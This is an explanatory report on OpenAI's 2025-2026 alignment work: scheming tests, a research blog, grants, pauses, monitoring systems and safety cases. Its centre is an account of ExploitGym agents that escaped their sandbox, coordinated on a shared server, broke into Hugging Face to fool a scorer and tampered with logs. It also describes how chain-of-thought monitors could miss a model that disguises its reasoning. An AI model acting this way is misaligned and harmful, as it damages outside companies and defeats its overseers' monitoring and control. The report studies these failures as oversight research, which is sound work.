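In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, after relaxing some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) published its half of the results on 27 August. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the instruction hierarchy very well, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and hallucinated more.

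OpenAI tested for scheming in 13 situations and ran each 100 times. In one, an agent had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then faced a strong temptation to use it. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while Opus 4 and o4-mini schemed more. There was almost no difference between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. Reasoning didn't consistently help, since each company's best and worst results came from reasoning models.

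OpenAI had developed almost all of these situations to expose faults in its own smaller reasoning models, so the comparison may have favoured Claude. In its chain of thought, o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided the language of deception even while deceiving someone. A chain-of-thought monitor that works well on one company's models may therefore work poorly on another's.

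Anthropic's tests covered some subjects that OpenAI's did not, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. OpenAI said Anthropic's tests confirmed its own finding that o3 was robust in many situations. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse than reasoning models. Each company had its models checked by people who hadn't built them, though each still chose its own tests and wrote its own report.

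### A research blog and a grant

OpenAI launched a blog for its alignment researchers in December 2025. In *Hello World*, OpenAI compared the blog to a lab notebook and said it would include "work that otherwise wouldn't have been published". Some of the return to alignment was therefore probably a change in what OpenAI published rather than in what its researchers studied.

The post described the research as a way to safely develop and deploy increasingly capable AI, especially AI that can recursively improve itself. OpenAI addressed whether to build such AI only in a footnote, where it wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that research could help in deciding whether the whole field should slow down.

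The blog uses "misalignment" broadly. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to look for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user became unhappier, and then to work out what the model had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. In one, ChatGPT invented progress on work it couldn't do. In another, it ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue.

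A count of OpenAI's posts about misalignment would overstate how much it published on keeping AI under control, because the posts cover merely annoying behavior, such as repeating a question, as well as deception, such as inventing progress. Using models as judges could still help with control, because more capable judges found more real failures and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1.

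OpenAI also funded outside research. According to Business Today (2026), it announced $7.5 million on 19 February 2026 for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives OpenAI's share as £5.6 million of a £27 million total, or about a fifth. Anthropic had backed the fund since its launch in July 2025. The first round received more than 800 applications and supported 60 projects.

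OpenAI had no influence over which projects received money. OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that outside researchers can explore theoretical ideas that don't suit any one company's plans, and that the field needs such work in case today's main methods stop working on more advanced AI. The funded projects fit this aim. One applies the economics of incentives to controlling AI systems, and another tries to make the results of AI training more predictable.

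The new grant probably supported a wider range of ideas than the Superalignment Fast Grants. OpenAI's contribution is also clearer, because it gave the full $7.5 million itself. That is less than 1% of the $1 billion that OpenAI promised cyber defenders later that year.

### Why OpenAI returned to the subject

The Preparedness Framework probably made misalignment research easier to justify, but its Research Categories can't be the main reason OpenAI returned to publishing it. OpenAI introduced the categories for sandbagging and undermining safeguards in April 2025, a month after it published Baker's study. It had been revising the framework since at least February, so the same concerns may have influenced both. The categories are a better explanation for the anti-scheming study, which measured these kinds of behaviour. In August 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it tracked deception through the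 framework and planned to publish more research on deception soon.

There is little evidence that new staff prompted the return to publishing misalignment research. Dupré la Tour had already worked on sparse autoencoders for Superalignment, and Heidecke, who was running Safety Systems, co-wrote the persona paper. OpenAI was advertising for alignment and safety researchers when it launched the blog, but it had published most of these studies by then.

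The arrival of reasoning models best explains OpenAI's return to publishing misalignment research. Their chains of thought made the reward-hacking and anti-scheming studies possible, and the training that made them more capable also produced new misbehaviour to study. Outside researchers also helped determine what OpenAI studied. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, Apollo helped design the scheming tests, and OpenAI's midtraining experiment used another group's documents.

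OpenAI's plan to automate its research gave it a practical reason to continue its misalignment research. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, an October 2025 talk about the joint study with Apollo, presented the automation of AI research as a reason developers would need models they could trust. Altman announced the target of an automated researcher by 2028 that same month.

### How the questions differed from Superalignment's

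The Superalignment team had to use substitutes for the superhuman AI it wanted people to supervise. The later studies mostly examined how existing models misbehaved, whether people could detect the misbehavior, and whether more training would stop it, so their results can be useful immediately. The anti-scheming results apply to o3 itself, even if they overstate the improvement, whereas applying the weak-to-strong results to a superhuman model requires a further argument.

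The two programmes still had a lot in common. GPT-4o monitored a more capable reasoning model, so a weaker system was helping to supervise a stronger one, as in weak-to-strong generalization. The persona study continued Superalignment's search for signs of problems inside models. The experiment with a hidden goal closely resembled the stress test that Leike and Sutskever had planned.

The later studies focused much less on how to train a model when nobody can judge its work. In most of them, the researchers had designed the situation or had a grader they trusted, so they could usually tell when a model had misbehaved. Wang and colleagues warned that detecting misbehavior may become harder with superhuman models. If people can't detect reward hacking in some field, models will learn to cheat there, and the cheating may lead to wider misalignment. The confessions experiment with a weak grader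 came closest to testing this, but the researchers knew the answers were getting worse only because they also had a stronger grader.

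## July to December 2026: incidents, pauses and alignment as a condition of training

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full capabilities. During the tests the models got out of their isolated environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next five months OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, shelved a model it had planned to release, and began to require evidence of alignment before its most advanced training could continue.

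### The Hugging Face incident

In ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, an agent has to use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these may have been impossible. Agents that were stuck found they could leave messages for one another on a shared server that supplied them with software. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

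The agents then used previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet, where they found exposed login details belonging to Hugging Face users. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July, the day agents also gained control of part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July and told the public a day later.

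An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of this activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' messages and chains of thought and reached a different conclusion in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and assumed that the automatic scorer would also check whether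 they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run that check. The agents broke into another company's systems to get around a rule that OpenAI wasn't applying, and the break-in didn't raise their scores.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many joined even though they recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This is hard to explain as ordinary reward hacking, since an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't take that risk.

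OpenAI identified four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It traced some of this to training. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training continued.

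### Why nobody stopped it

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents had been leaving messages on the server since May, and late that month an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. In June a security tool raised an alarm about agents in the same test, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. After the agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests three days later. The leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act as well as to notice.

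OpenAI was already monitoring the chains of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not in these tests. Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI later calculated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used the incident to make the system better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and detectors usually do well on cases their designers have just studied. OpenAI also found that its usual instructions and software for customers made models over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The original test lacked those protections because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full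 hacking ability.

The Preparedness Framework therefore contributed to the accident. It calls for measuring the dangers on its list with safeguards removed, and the models caused harm while OpenAI was doing this. The framework did require protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But OpenAI had treated the tests mainly as a way to learn about the danger, and had not protected them as if the tests themselves were dangerous.

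### What outsiders could check

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable". OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the main model themselves. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate.

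METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that the possibility of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions about the draft, but stood by its conclusions. The investigation is good evidence about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it can't confirm what OpenAI said about training or monitoring.

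A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms", and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, complained that OpenAI's technical report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's blog post of the same day did quote a good deal of it. He also complained that OpenAI thought the problem was "mostly prosaic". Many of the planned repairs fit that description, since they deal with broken tasks, shared servers and slow escalation. OpenAI acknowledged that future incidents might look different, and said its priority was to find methods that would also work on unforeseen kinds of misalignment.

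In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for further details and Alabama issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI had already written that the incident "should never have occurred", but also that the agents had combined several previously unknown flaws to get past an environment it had tested. The particular route was hard to foresee because the flaws were unknown, but the warnings of May and June make it much harder to argue that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen some kind of escape.

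### Astra and the August pause

While OpenAI was investigating, it found that an unrelated model, Astra, might be too capable to develop under its existing rules. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

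On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, but eight days later it listed them among its responses to that incident and, separately, to Astra.

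OpenAI's stoppages that summer and autumn differed in scope:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure research systems and extend monitoring | It resumed work under stricter controls |
| From 7 August | Astra work that didn't meet new security rules | Possible Critical hacking ability | Work resumed as each project met the rules |
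| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To get better security and more evidence of alignment | It restarted the run |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | It resumed training without live internet access |
| Reported on 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

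In the new monitoring system, small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated reviewers that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that they are false alarms. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

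OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. Constantin called it "a fifth of the machine", which overstates the amount. A monitored job that uses 100 units of compute to run a model needs about 20 more for the monitors, and OpenAI doesn't apply this system to everything it runs. The extra compute is still substantial, and it rises with the amount of work the models do.

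On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough to release the model. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that some legitimate defenders would therefore have to wait.

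OpenAI now had to guard against both criminals using Astra and Astra acting without authorisation. It tested for unauthorised action with a simulation based on the July incident, in which models worked on the hardest ExploitGym tasks but could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

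The improvement is large, but a model that scores zero may still fail sometimes. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero failures in 100 tests are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%. OpenAI's September post did not give the number of tests. OpenAI had also concentrated Astra's training on respecting restrictions and staying within its authorised scope, which is what this simulation measured.

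### From capability to evidence of alignment

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI chose a model's safeguards according to how much harm the model could do, and alignment mattered mainly as one possible safeguard. In August OpenAI decided that this was too narrow and wrote that it would "require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". The restrictions on Astra followed from the framework's existing rule on Critical models, but the demand for evidence of alignment in every important training run was new.

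OpenAI had built the model behind the July attack only for research, so rules about release would not have prevented it. In its technical report, the company promised to test alignment at every stage of a model's life, including in models it uses only internally or to train other models. It also said it would put more examples of safe behaviour into early training. During reinforcement learning, it would reward agents for stopping when a task was broken and train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

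OpenAI also set up "intervention thresholds" for misalignment that appears during training. The most serious behaviour calls for immediate containment. For less serious problems, staff can correct the model during the run or fix the cause before the next one. This is the closest OpenAI came to making alignment a condition of training in practice, because a bad result now triggers a response before the model is finished. But OpenAI published no values for the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how much misbehaviour it tolerates.

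### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki explained the change on 6 September in "An Alien Mind". He called alignment the core problem in AI research and divided it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal someone has given it. Value alignment is whether it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its goals are unclear, its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He wanted an AI to act with honesty, integrity and "love for humanity", whether or not it believes people are watching.

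An assistant that follows the instruction hierarchy and understands what its user wants shows goal alignment. The Hugging Face agents were very persistent in pursuing a goal, but they needed value alignment to recognise that no test result could justify attacking another company. Pachocki accepts that the two kinds of alignment overlap, because caring about someone's goal includes working out the intentions behind it. He considers value alignment more important in the long term.

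Developers mainly use two kinds of training to produce it, and Pachocki sees a different weakness in each.

In the first, they add alignment to reinforcement learning. A grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with written principles and rewards those that follow them. This works well on average, but depends on which situations the training covers. The Hugging Face agents, for example, had learned one boundary but not the broader principle, so they mostly kept to a rule against tricking people but still broke into computers without permission.

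The alternative relies on what a model learns from text before reinforcement learning. Developers can add documents that encourage good behaviour, or get the model to adopt a well-behaved character it has already learned from its training data. Pachocki worries that later training on very hard tasks can undo this. The model may still produce thoughts that sound principled, but distort them to justify whatever achieves the goal. OpenAI's experiment with stories about well-behaved AI supports his caution, since the stories' effect had largely disappeared by the time the models worked as agents.

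Both weaknesses concern generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. The 2022 dispute over inner alignment was also about generalisation, and Leike told the plan's critics that he had seen no convincing demonstration of the problem in language models. The Hugging Face agents openly discussed what they were doing in their chains of thought, so they don't quite demonstrate it either. But four years after that dispute, OpenAI's chief scientist agreed with the critics that good behaviour in training is not enough.

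Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of generalisation, at least without help from more powerful AI. Researchers therefore have to check each model by observation, and he considers this arguably more important at present than the training methods themselves. OpenAI's main tool for it has been the chain of thought, which it tries not to reward or punish. He gave three reasons why the tool is getting weaker:

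- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets models solve more problems without writing out any reasoning.

This is why he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to limit progress. OpenAI can make a model more capable with more compute, but if it can't tell how the extra training has changed the model's behaviour, it has no good grounds for taking the next step. He hopes to improve monitoring by combining chains of thought with detectors that read a model's internal activity, and with methods such as confessions.

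However, a company with poor monitoring can still train a larger model unless it agrees to stop or someone makes it stop. Pachocki recognises this in his essay, where he calls for "widely mandated safety bars" enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

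In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz raised the related danger of a race to the bottom in which developers stop protecting their models' chains of thought. A company that gives up readable reasoning might gain some performance, and its rivals would then be under pressure to do the same.

Pachocki also predicted that the line between misuse and misalignment would blur. A criminal might train an agent to do harm, and the agent might then go further than the criminal intended. OpenAI had set up separate programmes for the two problems in 2023, but a developer would need protection against both to deal with such an agent.

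### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The stricter rules led OpenAI to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI disclosed this in November. The pause was wider than the one in August and came less than a month after the company had restarted its largest run under new security requirements. The improved containment had therefore failed in at least one respect, but this time OpenAI stopped before anything comparable to the July attack happened.

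OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026), published on 23 October, describes how the company rebuilt its training environment to work offline and used its strongest models to attack it. The attacks uncovered ways to escape isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between separate tasks, the same general kinds of failure as in July. This approach means that OpenAI relies on its most capable models to check whether it can contain them.

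During the September pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the interim head of Safety Systems, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that the new framing affected a real decision. OpenAI had held back Astra in August because it was so capable, as the Preparedness Framework required, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. OpenAI probably had a commercial reason too, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. But in April 2025 it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, whereas in 2026 it gave up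 a planned launch.

### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases. It wanted structured documentation of technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

The central claim of a safety case for a training run might be that the model won't harm anyone outside the company. A developer could support it by showing that the model rarely tries to exceed its limits, that monitors quickly detect when it does, and that containment holds while people respond. In July all three of these supporting claims would have failed. The models often tried to exceed their limits, no chain-of-thought monitor was running on the test, and a shared server gave them a way out. The failures also made one another worse,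 because any agent that found a weakness could tell hundreds of others. A good safety case would have to cover many copies of a model working together, even if the developer meant them to work alone.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to decide how fast AI should advance. In the version he criticises, a company must convince outside auditors before deploying a model. He thinks this check could come too late. If you are driving towards a cliff, he argues, waiting until the edge to brake is a bad idea, even if you know exactly where the edge is. A company could also cause harm without deploying anything, for example if someone stole its research.

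OpenAI's guidelines partly address this, because they apply while a model is still in training. They do less to address his other objection, that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue, and a company could win approval without reducing the risks. Pachocki's account of monitoring suggests that this is a serious problem, since a safety case can be no better than its evidence. The documentation could still be useful in a smaller way, because someone writing down why it was safe to restart ExploitGym on 7 July would have had to ask what the agents had been doing on the server.

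### Reviews and outside assessors

In November OpenAI turned these ideas into a procedure that requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI concentrates first on containment and alignment tests, then, once customers use the model, on protecting against misuse and misalignment. The Japanese article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

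OpenAI can stop the output of any research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. For problems that don't trigger an automatic stop, the August targets allow up to 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for staff to assess it, so a model could act for about an hour before staff order a halt. This is much faster than in July, when OpenAI took more than a week to notice the problem, but it may still be slow for agents that can share a new attack with hundreds of others in a few hours.

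Internal reviews are weak because the company judges its own work. On 16 November OpenAI took up the idea of embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that this approach allows deeper and more flexible assessment of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. The July incident involved such a risk. Outsiders testing the finished GPT-5.6 Sol could not have learned about the message board, but an assessor inside the company in June could have asked why the security alarm had gone off.

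Embedded assessors could also do some of the work of the independent audits that OpenAI promised in 2023, a promise it dropped in 2025. How much they can do depends on whether they choose what to examine and can publish without the company's approval. The METR and Redwood investigators also worked inside OpenAI and learned a great deal, but they had agreed with the company on seven questions to answer, and it could remove non-public information from their report.

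### The proposal for shared thresholds

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, and OpenAI said its own pause had hurt it competitively. It had been asking for common rules since the summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) backed mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026), OpenAI promised concrete proposals for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by labs and governments.

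Altman and Brockman then proposed a plan, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, and the limits would move as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model.

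To judge when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI proposes using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a passage probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two would lower the perplexity to 2. OpenAI decided to publish how its scores had changed over time to help establish a common measure.

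Perplexity suits this purpose better than it might seem, because it measures what pretraining improves, and Pachocki wrote that better pretraining lets models do more without written reasoning. A falling score could be a sign that chains of thought are becoming less informative. But perplexity measures little of what a model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning, which is where the Hugging Face agents learned to probe their surroundings. Companies would also have to measure it in the same way on the same text, and make sure that no model had seen that text in training.

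OpenAI left open both the limits and what a developer must do to pass the check. Competitors are most likely to disagree about these parts, since a company with weak monitoring would presumably want a looser check than one with good monitoring. The plan combines OpenAI's two approaches. Capability determines when a developer has to stop and provide evidence about the model and its safeguards, and that evidence determines whether the developer can continue.

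### What counts as evidence

When OpenAI published *How we measure alignment* on 3 December, it could draw on tests, chains of thought and records of real use, but the events of 2026 had shown how each can mislead.

Tests are the easiest kind of evidence to repeat and compare, but they are better at finding misalignment than at ruling it out. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results were good grounds for shelving it, because a model that deceives people in a test is capable of deception. Its perfect result in the simulated attack is weaker evidence of alignment, since the model might have recognised the test, or might misbehave in a situation the test didn't cover.

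Chains of thought can reveal why a model did something. Without them, investigators would probably have gone on believing that the Hugging Face agents were trying to get the answers. But this worked because the agents wrote down their plans freely. They tried to tamper with the records of their actions, and at least 7% of the agents METR examined succeeded on a small scale, but they made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and METR wasn't sure why. A later model that disguised its reasoning would look safer under the same monitoring.

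Records of real use include situations that test designers wouldn't have imagined, such as hundreds of agents organising themselves on a software server. But the records come from events that have already happened, and they help only if someone understands them in time. OpenAI had records of the message board for about two months before the attack, but the people who could have stopped the tests didn't know what the records meant.

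## What can be counted: compute, staff, grants and papers, 2022 to 2026

No public budget shows how much OpenAI spends on safety research. Outsiders have counted departures, papers, grants and promises of compute. Most of these counts cover different people, subjects or years, so they can't be combined into a single series. But their dates can help show whether spending followed each new framing.

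### Staff

The best-known estimate of OpenAI's AGI safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined the company in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He had left four months earlier, so he presumably relied partly on friends who still worked there. He also used his own judgment about whose work counted. He said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

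In October, Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. This claim is broader than Kokotajlo's estimate, which didn't cover people who worked on the safety of existing products.

Kahn puts the Superalignment team at about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. Kokotajlo's figure of 16 covers a type of work rather than a single team, so the difference does not show that nine people left over the summer.

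Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote the 2022 plan, had all left by the end of August 2024, as had Collin Burns and Steven Bills, who led the weak-to-strong and neuron papers. OpenAI could have kept its headcount steady by replacing them and still lost much of its experience with those methods.

There is no comparable figure for 2026. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on each of their safety teams. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects but gave no staff numbers. Six of the eight dealt mainly with alignment, including one called "Automating Alignment", and two dealt with dangerous capabilities. The list shows that people were still working on the 2022 goal, but each team could have two members or fifty. The 2022 plan gave no team size either, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has more alignment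 researchers now than it did then.

### Papers

The Future of Life Institute also counted safety papers by year:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute added later work. The list covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and leaves out model cards and papers on hallucinations. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, which appears to be an earlier version, carried a warning that the spreadsheet was "currently unreliable" and the selection was picky.

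OpenAI's paper count was highest in 2024, the year it lost its Superalignment team. The count for the first five months of 2026 is five, a rate of 12 a year, the same as in 2024. The numbers are too small to support much, but they suggest that the return to misalignment changed the subject of OpenAI's safety papers more than their number. They don't fit the idea that OpenAI stopped publishing safety research in 2024 and started again in 2025.

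The count also depends on what OpenAI allows its researchers to publish. Kokotajlo told Goldman there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, the 2024 total understates how much work researchers did.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers by subject, all from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, ten about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. Only one involved building a deliberately misaligned model. None was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting, or about controlling a model that might be misaligned. These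 figures combine the three companies, and Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers.

Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to study deliberately misaligned models or interacting systems. Research on misaligned models could alarm the public and invite regulation. Work on interacting systems could make products more useful. But when several systems cause a failure together, it is hard to tell which developer is to blame, so companies have less reason to fear for their reputations or expect regulation. The researchers were at least partly wrong about misaligned models, which OpenAI trained for several studies in 2025. Their concern about interacting systems looks well founded after the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together.

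*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts research on released products in papers that five companies, including OpenAI, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It divides credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, the five companies together produced only six papers on behavioural problems such as sycophancy, persuasion and addictive design. But the search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, and it ended a month before the ChatGPT update that flattered users, so it missed most of OpenAI's work on sycophancy and users in distress. The data also lacked the InstructGPT paper's citations, which number about 13,000.

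It isn't clear how much OpenAI has published in total. Strauss and colleagues count 64 OpenAI papers on generative AI of every kind. PARAT, a database of companies' AI research, lists 166 AI articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 20 (12%) are about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* started from 59 posts on OpenAI's blog and used a language model to classify them by title alone. The share of OpenAI's research that is about safety therefore depends on which publications are counted, and anyone quoting a share should say which ones were.

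### Outside assessments

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C overall, down from C+ the previous winter. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was the second highest, after Anthropic's 2.66. OpenAI got a C+ for risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, and a D+ for existential safety, which includes its alignment strategy, internal monitoring and safety research.

The gap between those two grades is weak evidence about OpenAI's own priorities, because Anthropic got the same grades. At most, it might suggest that OpenAI was better at measuring named dangers than at planning to control very capable AI. Seven experts graded the companies using their own weights and mostly public evidence, which favours companies that disclose more. One indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which is a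 policy position, not research.

The evidence ended on 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident, but the institute had already recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access to a model. In its survey answers, more than a year after publishing the second Preparedness Framework, OpenAI described implementation as "in progress". Anthropic and Meta called their frameworks substantially implemented, and Google DeepMind called its own fully implemented.

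*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's safeguards against misuse at 40%, tied for the highest with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No company provided proof that its safeguards met their thresholds. OpenAI was one of two companies that described outside verification of their safeguards, and it made that verification optional. The scores are based on what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company could raise its score by improving the document, without doing new research.

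### Two different 20% figures

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by that July, spread over four years, whereas its 2026 estimate is that monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute being monitored. A spokesperson described the monitoring overhead as an internal research cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

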